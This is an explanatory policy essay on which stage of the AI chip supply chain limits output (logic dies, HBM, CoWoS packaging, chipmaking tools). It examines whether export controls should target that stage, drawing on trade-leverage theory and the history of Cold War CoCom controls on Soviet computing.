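# Aiming AI hardware controls at the supply stage that limits output

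## How an AI chip is made and what it means for a stage to bind

An AI chip is a packaged processor for training or running artificial intelligence models. It holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the logic dies. Companies in a handful of countries make these parts, which has helped the United States restrict China's purchases of AI chips and the machines for making them since October 2022, and of HBM since December 2024. Other proposals would use the same supply chain to track chips after sale, or to check that countries keep to an international agreement on computing power. Every such measure has to act at some point along the chain, and the choice of point matters because one stage usually limits how many chips are produced.

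### From chipmaking tools to servers

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Four US companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the leading chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Their engineers depend on electronic design automation software, which IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists among the inputs needed to design a chip and validate the design.

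Fabrication needs chipmaking tools. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and it also leads in the previous generation, immersion DUV. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. A foundry, a company that fabricates chips designed by others, installs these machines in a cleanroom and uses them to build circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across.

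Leading AI chips use the process generations labeled 5 nm and 3 nm (the labels no longer correspond to any measured length). *Methodology*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's data set on chip components, puts the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's (TSMC's) share of world capacity at these generations between 85% and 95%. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States hold most of the rest, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, trails them. Each wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies. Epoch assumes that 50% to 85% of dies work, with the share falling as dies get larger.

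Memory comes from separate factories. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, a bit of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Making more HBM therefore reduces the supply of memory for phones and PCs.

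Advanced packaging connects the logic dies to the memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, which sits on a substrate. Conventional packaging cannot connect the parts densely enough. TSMC does most of this work itself, though it has passed some to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor. Intel offers a rival process that Google and Amazon have begun to use. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) identified a bottleneck within this stage in the supply of ABF substrates, the laminated boards on which large AI packages rest.

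Nvidia's H100 package has a single large logic die with six memory positions around it, five of them active in most versions. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in data centre racks. Epoch assumes that the logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity are used about eight weeks before it ships.

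### Output as a minimum over stages

A chip takes these inputs in nearly fixed proportions. A spare logic die does not make up for a missing memory stack. The number of chips that an industry can make in a given period is therefore a minimum:

chips made = packaging yield × the smallest, over all stages, of (working output of the stage ÷ amount needed per chip)

Economists know this form as a Leontief production function. The stage with the smallest ratio is the binding stage, and every other stage has slack. Yield, the share of manufactured items that work, comes in twice. Faulty dies and faulty stacks reduce the working output of their own stages. A failure in packaging is more expensive, because it also destroys the good logic dies and memory inside the package. Epoch's formula for the wafers behind a given number of chips reflects this:

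logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Here "dies per wafer" already accounts for designs with several dies per chip. The formula for HBM also divides by packaging yield, so if the packaging process improves, more chips can be made from the same supply of all the inputs.

To illustrate the minimum with invented numbers, suppose each chip needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line, and one package in ten fails.

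| Stage | Working output per month | Needed per chip | Packages it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 400,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,200,000 | 8 | 150,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 100,000 places | 1 | 100,000 |

Packaging is the stage that binds, so the industry starts 100,000 packages a month and finishes 90,000 chips. If the foundry doubles its output of logic dies, the industry still finishes 90,000 chips, and unused dies pile up. If instead packaging capacity triples to 300,000 a month, output rises by only half, to 135,000 chips, because there is only enough HBM for 150,000 packages. If the memory makers then double their output, logic dies become the limit, at 200,000 packages and 180,000 chips.

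The model is useful for thinking about export controls because taking capacity away works the same way. If a government cut off a quarter of the HBM in the table, the remaining 900,000 stacks would still be enough for 112,500 packages. That is more than the packaging lines can handle, so the country under the control would lose no chips. Cutting off half the HBM would make memory the binding stage and reduce output to 67,500. By contrast, cutting packaging capacity by even a tenth would immediately reduce output by a tenth.

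The binding stage can also change when factory capacity doesn't. If a new chip design uses sixteen memory stacks instead of eight, the same HBM supply covers only 75,000 packages, and memory becomes the binding stage. Something similar happened in 2025, when Nvidia moved to the B300, which has 288 GB of HBM compared with 141 GB in the earlier H200.

Which stage binds depends on the capacity that a given group of buyers can access, so it differs from place to place. US rules keep Chinese designers from using TSMC's leading lines and, since December 2024, from buying most foreign HBM. A new packaging plant in Taiwan may therefore relieve Nvidia's shortage without helping Chinese designers.

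### Which stage has limited world output

The most detailed public evidence on global bottlenecks comes from Epoch AI, which estimates how much of each input the four US designers consume. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then took its place, and Epoch expects that shortage to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as new AI chips move to 3 nm.

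Quarterly estimates show the constraint shifting from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. During 2025, TSMC expanded from about 39,000 packaging wafers a month to about 66,000, and the designers' share dropped to between 83% and 86%. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. However, a stage's share of spending is a poor guide to whether it binds, since packaging limited the whole industry's output when it made up less than a fifth of component spending.

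According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, the four designers consumed over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch infers that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks, because an AI designer who wants more advanced logic wafers can outbid makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment. For HBM and CoWoS, there are almost no other buyers to outbid, so getting more supply means waiting for new factories.

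This inference is reasonable, but the shares alone do not establish it. HBM and CoWoS are used almost entirely for AI chips, so the leading AI designers would take most of both even in a glut. This is less of a problem for CoWoS, because Epoch AI measures its supply as the capacity of the packaging lines, and 99% of capacity does indicate full lines. But Epoch measures HBM supply as the value of total sales, and a high share of sales is weak evidence of how many more stacks buyers wanted. The case that HBM was scarce depends on other evidence, namely that all three makers had effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch explains that the remainder in its tables combines purchases by other designers, idle lines and model error, so it does not measure spare capacity alone, and that the annual figures are more reliable than the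 quarterly ones.

Epoch's pages also give different figures. The methodology puts AI's 2025 shares at about 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic, while the separate analysis puts them at "over 90%" and 12%. Much of the gap probably comes from the time windows, because the separate analysis uses smaller supply totals, which give larger shares. It assumes that foundries make logic dies 16 weeks before a chip ships, so it compares the chips of 2025 with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The methodology assumes ten weeks, and its quarterly supply estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million. For packaging, the separate analysis divides by 580,000 to 625,000 wafers and the methodology by about 640,000. The two also treat unfinished stock differently. The launch article's figure of 11% for logic in 2024 and 2025 is hard to reconcile with the methodology's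 7% for 2024. On any of these counts, AI took most of the world's HBM and CoWoS in 2025 and around a tenth of its advanced logic.

There are no such shares for 2026 yet. A late November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* stops at the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch's only forward-looking figure is a benchmark of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Industry reporting points to logic as the main constraint. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory close behind and CoWoS easing. They expected AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not comparable with Epoch's 12%, which also covers 5 nm wafers and leaves out networking chips and most server processors. Still, the direction is clear enough. As AI crowds out phones,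 less capacity is left to win by outbidding other customers.

More 3 nm wafers could still go to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that shifting a quarter of those planned for smartphones in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. They add that each chip would still need HBM and packaging. The scarcest of these inputs would therefore still limit output. TSMC appears to plan its capacity the same way, since it has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot supply.

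Later reports only partly support this picture. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3 nm output at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still short of demand. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that packaging was also in short supply in the third quarter, six months after SemiAnalysis had seen it easing. Both accounts can be right, because a company that expands its stages at the same pace will have several near their limits at once. Easing the limit at any one stage then raises output very little.

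By December the complaint had moved further up the supply chain, to the toolmakers. 凤凰网's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, joked to customers at a ground-breaking ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to give them. According to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Wei blamed late deliveries from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research and told customers to take it up with them. This is weak evidence, because Wei was joking and had an interest in blaming someone else, and in March Chiam and colleagues had named cleanroom space as the obstacle. Tools and cleanrooms also limit output differently from the other stages. A missing lithography machine slows the growth of wafer capacity, so it affects chip output many months later rather than this month.

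### How US export controls reach the supply chain

Scarcity at a stage gives a government leverage only if its law, or an ally's, reaches the firms that work there. In the United States that law is mainly the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations describe controlled goods by their technical characteristics and set out which destinations and uses require a licence. BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and it often announces in advance how it is likely to decide, for example with a presumption of denial. The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, including many ordinary goods that could otherwise go to the same country without one.

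The foreign direct product rule extends these licensing requirements to some goods made abroad. A chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes with American tools or software can fall under US licensing even if it never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory has some American equipment, so the rule can apply to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as well as US firms. Each version of the rule applies only to specified technologies, products, and destinations or buyers. The Netherlands and Japan license exports of their own chipmaking tools under their own laws, and the US government has relied on persuading them to adopt similar limits.

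## What gives a government leverage over a supply stage

A government with legal authority over a supplier can stop a sale, but how much this hurts the buyer depends on whether it can get the same goods elsewhere or manage without them. Albert Hirschman based a theory of national power on this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to an IMF article on geoeconomics (2026), his central point was that two countries can both gain from trade without gaining equally, and that this inequality gives rise to power. The country that would lose less if trade stopped can ask for concessions in return for continuing it. Hirschman warned small countries against letting one great power take too large a share of their trade. He also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade was, which economists now call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly apply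 to firms.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) measures this sort of power across the whole network of world trade and finds that trade balances explain almost none of its variation.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman looked at networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Businesses tend to route their dealings through a few hubs because it is cheaper, and over time the hubs become very hard to avoid. A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. Chip tracking would rely on something like the panopticon effect, and export controls rely on the chokepoint effect.

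A state can use the chokepoint effect only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that jurisdiction. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries' governments may also have to act together. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 banks and other institutions. The United States and its European allies can shut a country's banks out of SWIFT, but only while they agree. On the internet, the US government could collect vast amounts of data passing through American companies, but it had no institution for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. The world oil market, as Farrell and Newman described it in 2019, had too many sellers to have a single point of control.

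The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on AI chips, and the foreign direct product rule gives it much of its jurisdiction. Agreement from other governments is harder to secure, because ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and SK Hynix all answer to them first. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, Rhodium Group's analysis of the Biden administration's last chip controls, identified Germany as a country that had so far resisted aligning its rules with Washington's.

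### A measure of the power to deny

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn dependence into a quantity. In their model a dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to withhold the inputs it controls unless foreign firms do what it asks. The firms comply as long as compliance costs them less than losing the inputs would. The hegemon's power is therefore the size of that loss:

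power = log(profit with access) − log(profit without access)

The loss can be worked out from spending shares and from how easily buyers switch suppliers. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Clayton and colleagues apply to trade data is:

power = β/(1 − β) × the sum over sectors of { Ω × 1/(1 − h) × log[1 − F + F × (1 − ω)^((h − 1)/(σ − 1))] }

- ω is the share of the target's foreign purchases in the sector that the hegemon or its coalition controls.
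- σ is the elasticity of substitution among foreign suppliers. The higher it is, the more easily buyers switch.
- h is the same elasticity between foreign and home-made versions.
- F is the foreign share of spending in the sector, and Ω is the sector's share of all spending on inputs.
- β describes returns to scale. Clayton and colleagues set it at 0.8, so that β/(1 − β) equals 4.

If the target makes none of the input at home, F equals 1 and h drops out. A single sector then contributes:

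power = β/(1 − β) × Ω × log[1/(1 − ω)] ÷ (σ − 1)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country imports all of a certain chip input, the input accounts for 5% of the country's producers' spending, and σ is 2. A coalition of allied suppliers shares the market with one outside supplier. If the coalition stops selling, the effective price of the input rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ω), because producers can buy only the outside supplier's version.

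| Coalition's share (ω) | Outsider's share | Price after cut-off | Power | Fall in profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 100 times | 0.92 | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times | 0.46 | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times | 0.32 | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 0.14 | 13% |

The coalition's power halves when an outside supplier grows from 1% to 10% of the market, and it loses 30% of the remainder when that supplier grows from 10% to 20%. Easier substitution also reduces power. With σ at 6, the value that Clayton and colleagues use for goods, 90% control gives a power of only 0.09. They use 1.78 for financial services, which is one reason they find finance so important to American power. *International Power* (2025) uses a different model, also based on import shares and ease of substitution, in which the target can threaten to retaliate.

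The formula needs care when applied to chips. It holds prices constant, so it assumes that the outside supplier can sell as much as anyone wants. Clayton and colleagues intend it for the medium run and leave the time needed to build new capacity to later research, but that time is often the main problem in chipmaking. An outside supplier with a tenth of the market and full factories offers little relief in the first year, so the table understates the initial harm from a cut-off. The formula also assumes that producers can substitute one kind of input for another, whereas a chip needs logic dies and memory in nearly fixed proportions. Losing an input that accounts for a small share of spending can therefore stop production altogether.

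### Scarcity and concentration

The formula does not measure whether an input is in short supply. A stage can have a shortage without being a chokepoint, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Suppliers within allied legal reach | Suppliers dispersed or outside allied reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | HBM in 2025 and 2026: allies can deny it, and the loss is hard to make good | Older types of chip during the COVID pandemic: carmakers ran short, but no coalition controlled the supply |
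| Plentiful | SWIFT messaging: capacity is ample, yet exclusion does serious damage | Crude oil as Farrell and Newman described it in 2019: a buyer can turn to another seller |

Memory is both a chokepoint and in short supply. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are within allied reach, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes much of an estimated 50% rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025 to their shift of production towards HBM. A chokepoint can also exist without a shortage. The SWIFT payment messaging network can carry another message at almost no cost, but a bank outside it cannot easily reach the banks inside it. Design software is the closest equivalent in the chip supply chain, because a vendor can issue another licence at almost no cost and a few mostly American firms dominate the market.

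Cheap goods can also give a rival government leverage. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that older chips are low-margin commodities, yet a country that made a large share of them could bring an advanced economy to a halt. It cites China's controls on refined rare earths as a sign that Beijing is willing to use this kind of leverage.

Scarcity adds to a government's leverage once it has the legal reach. Outside suppliers with full order books cannot replace the withheld goods. Refusing to sell also costs the allied supplier less, because other customers will take the goods. ASML's finance chief told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of where the factories are. Gregory Allen quotes the remark in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International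 Studies.

### The argument for aiming at the binding stage

The case for targeting whichever stage is scarcest is intuitive, but it depends on several assumptions:

1. At any given time, one stage limits how many AI chips the target country can make.
2. The governments imposing the control can tell which stage it is.
3. The same stage will still be the limit when the control takes effect.
4. The governments can stop the target from getting that stage's output.
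5. The target cannot replace or work around the lost supply before the control has served its purpose.

Therefore, denying that stage will reduce the target's chip output more than denying any other.

A chip uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so one supply stage limits output. This largely holds even when several stages are nearly tied as the bottleneck, as at TSMC in 2026, because a cut at any of them still lowers output. The relevant bottleneck is the target's own, which may differ from the world's.

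Finding that bottleneck is harder. Even for world supply, the evidence that HBM was scarce in 2025 came partly from reports that producers had sold out. Data on Chinese supply are more limited. Allen's figures put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6% in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%, and neither figure would include machines that Huawei builds for its own secretive network of factories. Analysts who disagree this much about market shares will struggle to tell which stage has spare capacity.

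The world's tightest supply stage appears to have changed twice between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, so a control that takes months to draft and negotiate with allies could easily arrive after the shortage has moved to another stage. This risk is smaller for China's supply than for the world market, since a strict control can itself keep a stage scarce in China.

A government's legal reach varies by stage, and suppliers adjust to its limits. Early US controls on chipmaking tools often covered only goods shipped from the United States. Allen finds that the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. The ratio rose because the companies were shipping more from plants abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this change began as a legal way around the controls.

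The assumption that the target cannot replace the supply is the weakest, because scarcity is not evidence for it. A stage's output may be scarce because demand rose faster than anyone could add capacity, and the resulting high prices give new firms a reason to enter. The target may also find a workaround. Export controls have kept ASML from delivering any EUV machine to China, but *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) forecasts that Chinese firms will print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026 on several hundred older DUV machines.

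Even if all five assumptions hold, the conclusion follows only when controls cut off part of a stage's supply, not all of it. In the previous section's invented example, losing a quarter of the HBM did not reduce output, but losing all of it would have stopped production, as would losing all the packaging. Complete denial makes any essential stage the one that limits output. Today's bottleneck therefore matters most to a government that expects some supply to get past its controls, or that wants results within months.

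### The rival rule: aim at the stage that takes longest to replace

If complete denial works at any essential stage, the best target may be the stage that the other side will need longest to replace, even if it has slack today, because the damage will last longest there. McGuire (2025) applied this reasoning to chipmaking tools in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling them the most decisive leverage point that the United States has over China in technology. McGuire argued that advanced chips cannot be made without American and allied tools, and that tools are uniquely hard for China to produce for itself.

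The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) argued that sweeping controls were hastening China's rise, but it still wanted Washington to keep the allied restrictions on EUV machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools. There is also some evidence that tools take longer to replace than chips. Allen cites a September 2024 review in which Bernstein judged that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

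The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country makes 100,000 AI chips a month. Denying it memory would halve output at once, but domestic factories would replace the missing memory after a year, so the country would lose 600,000 chips. Denying it new tools would have no effect for two years, while existing machines and stocks of parts lasted, and would then halve output for six years, for a loss of 3.6 million chips. The tool control does far more damage in total, but its cumulative effect does not match the memory control's until the end of the third year. The choice depends on when the government needs the effect. Officials who believe that the next two years of AI development will be decisive have reason to prefer restricting memory, the bottleneck.

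The rival rule also has problems. A tool can be nearly impossible to copy and still not be necessary, as China's use of DUV machines in place of EUV shows. Time to replace must therefore include the time needed to find a workaround, which is hard to predict. Tools already in a factory also keep working after sales stop, which is why Rhodium Group emphasizes servicing. It describes the US strategy as a bet that Chinese yields will fall to critically low levels if foreign engineers stop maintaining the machines.

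American policy has followed neither rule closely. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the Biden administration first blocked advanced chips, then the tools and software for making them, and then the components China might use to build its own tools. Hosts of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, objected to this gradual approach, comparing it to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China learn to make each missing piece before the next is removed.

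### How leverage wears out

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper that applies this literature to AI supply chains, calls concentrated control of inputs a durable form of power. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, that power is less secure because other governments foresee the threat, subsidise home alternatives and discourage their firms from relying on the hegemon. In their model, the first few percent of outside supply reduce the hegemon's power the most, so these governments do not have to replace everything it supplies.

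Stockpiling is the quickest response. Since 2022 the US government has said that it will update its controls every year, which gives buyers a reason to order early. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought, so many machines were probably still waiting for installation. Huawei had earlier built up a stock of American chips equal to several years of demand. A stockpile delays a control's effect by roughly the size of the stock divided by the rate of use, which can amount to years if buyers expect the control.

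Substitution takes longer and can begin before any control applies. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, working full time to remove American technology from its production. No significant US control applied to YMTC then, but the company had seen the US cut off ZTE, a telecoms firm, from American chips the year before. Farrell and Newman had already called the ZTE case a turning point in the Chinese government's thinking about foreign suppliers.

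State money helps new suppliers enter the market. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), cite an estimate of $150 billion in Chinese public funding for chips since 2014. They think customers mattered more than funding, because Chinese firms had preferred better foreign products for decades despite official pressure, and changed their minds only when they feared losing access to them. By their account, domestic toolmakers held 10–15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025.

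The costs to allied companies can also weaken a coalition. Toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have been growing much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not begun to design out American equipment. According to Columbia Business School, a study of more than 800,000 corporate documents by Clayton, Maggiori, Schreger and Antonio Coppola found that rivals less exposed to foreign suppliers sometimes gain market share when governments apply economic pressure. An allied government whose firms lose business has less reason to keep enforcing the controls. Farrell and Newman regard this as the most serious danger to American network power, because allies are best placed to control key hubs or build alternatives.

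Allen replies that China was trying to replace foreign chip technology long before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets for tools, including domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Research spending by the largest Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate production of solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States had placed no controls on that equipment.

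This shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but it doesn't settle whether they sped up its progress. Allen accepts that they strengthened the desire for Chinese suppliers, but argues that a lack of desire was not what had held those suppliers back. Shivakumar and colleagues answer that customers' reluctance was an obstacle and that the controls removed it. The rise in domestic tool share since 2024, which Allen's study came too early to cover, supports their view. But part of that rise may be an after-effect of stockpiling. Heavy purchases of foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 would have held the domestic share down, and it would have recovered once those purchases slowed, even if Chinese firms had not progressed any faster. The gains are also probably mostly in tools for older chips.

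This disagreement bears on whether restraint would preserve leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records the view that selling China more chips could keep its firms reliant on American suppliers. Clayton and colleagues give this some theoretical support. In their model, a hegemon can gain power by committing to limited coercion, provided other countries believe the commitment, because they then have less reason to build alternatives. Allen thinks that no change in American or allied policy would now persuade China to abandon its effort to replace foreign tools. If he is right, holding back would give up the immediate effect of the controls without saving much leverage for later.

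## The Cold War embargo on computers and microelectronics

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers, chips and chipmaking machines to the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. They coordinated these limits through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. Declassified American studies from those years describe which parts of a computer the Soviet Union struggled to make, what it bought or smuggled, and how far behind it remained.

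### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish a member that broke its rules. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concludes that CoCom probably rested on an unwritten gentlemen's agreement. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg began work in January 1950. Eight more countries had joined by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan, and Spain and Australia followed much later. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) describes a Paris headquarters with no nameplate or phone book entry. CoCom was secretive partly because publicity might have forced some members to leave, since the controls were unpopular at home or did not fit their laws.

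Members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The industrial list caused most of the disputes. Members agreed to embargo some of its items, cap the quantities of others, and sell the rest only if they monitored how buyers used them. OTA reproduces an estimate that the embargo list had 86 items in 1949, 285 during the Korean War and 149 in 1976.

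A company could still ask its government to seek an exception for a single sale. Delegates considered these requests every week and had to approve them unanimously, but they seldom objected. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States opposed 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, by which time computers made up most of it. American exporters filed about half of all requests, because they led the world in computers.

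American aid had helped hold the group together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a US law, the Battle Act, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose their aid, although no president ever ended aid for this reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the United States had lost much of this leverage over its allies.

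### The Bucy report and keystone equipment

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, concluded that the United States was controlling the wrong things. It found that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", mattered far more than finished products or basic research. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force behind the report. Its four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (the field that includes chips), all reached the same conclusion about know-how. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state subcommittee.

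Their reasoning was that a product gives its buyer only the use of that product. Engineers who take it apart can rarely work out how to manufacture it by current methods. Know-how, by contrast, lets the buyer make the product, improve it and move on to others, and the seller can never take it back. The panel therefore wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- sets of design and manufacturing information with detailed instructions
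- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing
- products that come with advanced training or information on operation, use or maintenance.

A keystone machine completes a production line and lets the factory use the line fully. The clearest example is the only unusual machine needed to make a product, when general-purpose equipment can do the rest. The machine does not teach its buyer to design the product, but Bucy's panel thought buying it could be a country's only way to expand production quickly. A keystone machine is similar to a binding stage, except that the panel looked for machines that were unique, whether or not they were scarce.

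The panel also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, came first. Processing equipment with know-how came sixth, and the same equipment without know-how came eleventh. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data came fourteenth, and trade exhibits came last. Bucy and his colleagues admitted that the order was somewhat arbitrary, but the four subcommittees had ranked the methods similarly.

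Much of the report dealt with how officials used their limited attention. The Commerce Department received more than 200 licence requests a day and appeared to give each the same weight. The panel proposed to shorten CoCom's list drastically, clear most product sales quickly and spend the time saved on the few dangerous cases. It would still have controlled products of direct military importance, judging them by their capabilities rather than by buyers' promises about their use. The panel put little faith in inspections after a sale, because these checks relied on sellers to report their own customers.

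Bucy's panel did not expect any lead to last. It argued that if two countries were improving the same technology step by step, the gap would narrow despite controls, so officials should approve a sale once it would save the buyer little time. It advised them to withhold the key elements of a breakthrough for as long as possible. These recommendations suited the companies on the panel, which sold products and had commercial reasons to guard their production methods.

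Congress copied the three categories almost word for word into the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. The Act required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies and publish a first version by October 1980. It also barred officials from requiring a licence for goods that the target country could get elsewhere in sufficient quantity and quality, unless the president found that dropping the control would harm national security.

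The resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List fell out of use. According to DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List*, the Pentagon eventually took the public version off the internet and warned that the restricted version was out of date. Export officials no longer used the list for its original purpose of deciding on licences.

### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

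In the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers, called Ryad, modelled on IBM's System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, recalled that a senior Soviet academician had leaked the decision around 1964, but the official history dated it to December 1969. By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had agreed to help.

The CIA's Office of Economic Research wrote in *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) that copying a proven IBM design would save the Soviets development costs, let them run IBM's large stock of software, and allow them to fill gaps with compatible Western equipment. The CIA thought this sound in principle, but by 1973 the program was at least three years late. It estimated that Moscow had hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad computers a year by 1975 but would probably manage a few hundred.

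To explain the shortfall, the CIA compared what 3,000 of the simpler machines would need with what Soviet factories made in 1972. The last column shows output divided by the amount needed per machine.

| Input | Needed for 3,000 Ryads | Soviet output in 1972 | Ryads it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million | 1,500–2,400 |
| Ferrite memory cores | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits | 1,000 |
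| Magnetic disc units | 10,000 | negligible | almost none |

Disc drives were by a wide margin the stage that limited output. The other figures are upper limits, because the armed forces and other computer programs also wanted the best circuits. So an outside government could sometimes identify a rival's scarcest input, at least when the shortage was this severe. The US government had also recently refused to let an American company sell the Soviet Union two plants for magnetic tape and disc packs, worth nearly $50 million, but France and Japan had supplied some equipment for making disc drives.

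### How far behind Soviet computers were

Twelve years later, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic discs | about 10 years |

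These figures understate the Soviet lag because they are based on first deliveries, which don't measure quality or volume. Including quality and volume would have added about four years to the gap in mainframes. The Soviet Union also had no supercomputer, nine years after the first commercial American one. Magnetic discs, the scarcest input in 1973, were still one of its two worst weaknesses.

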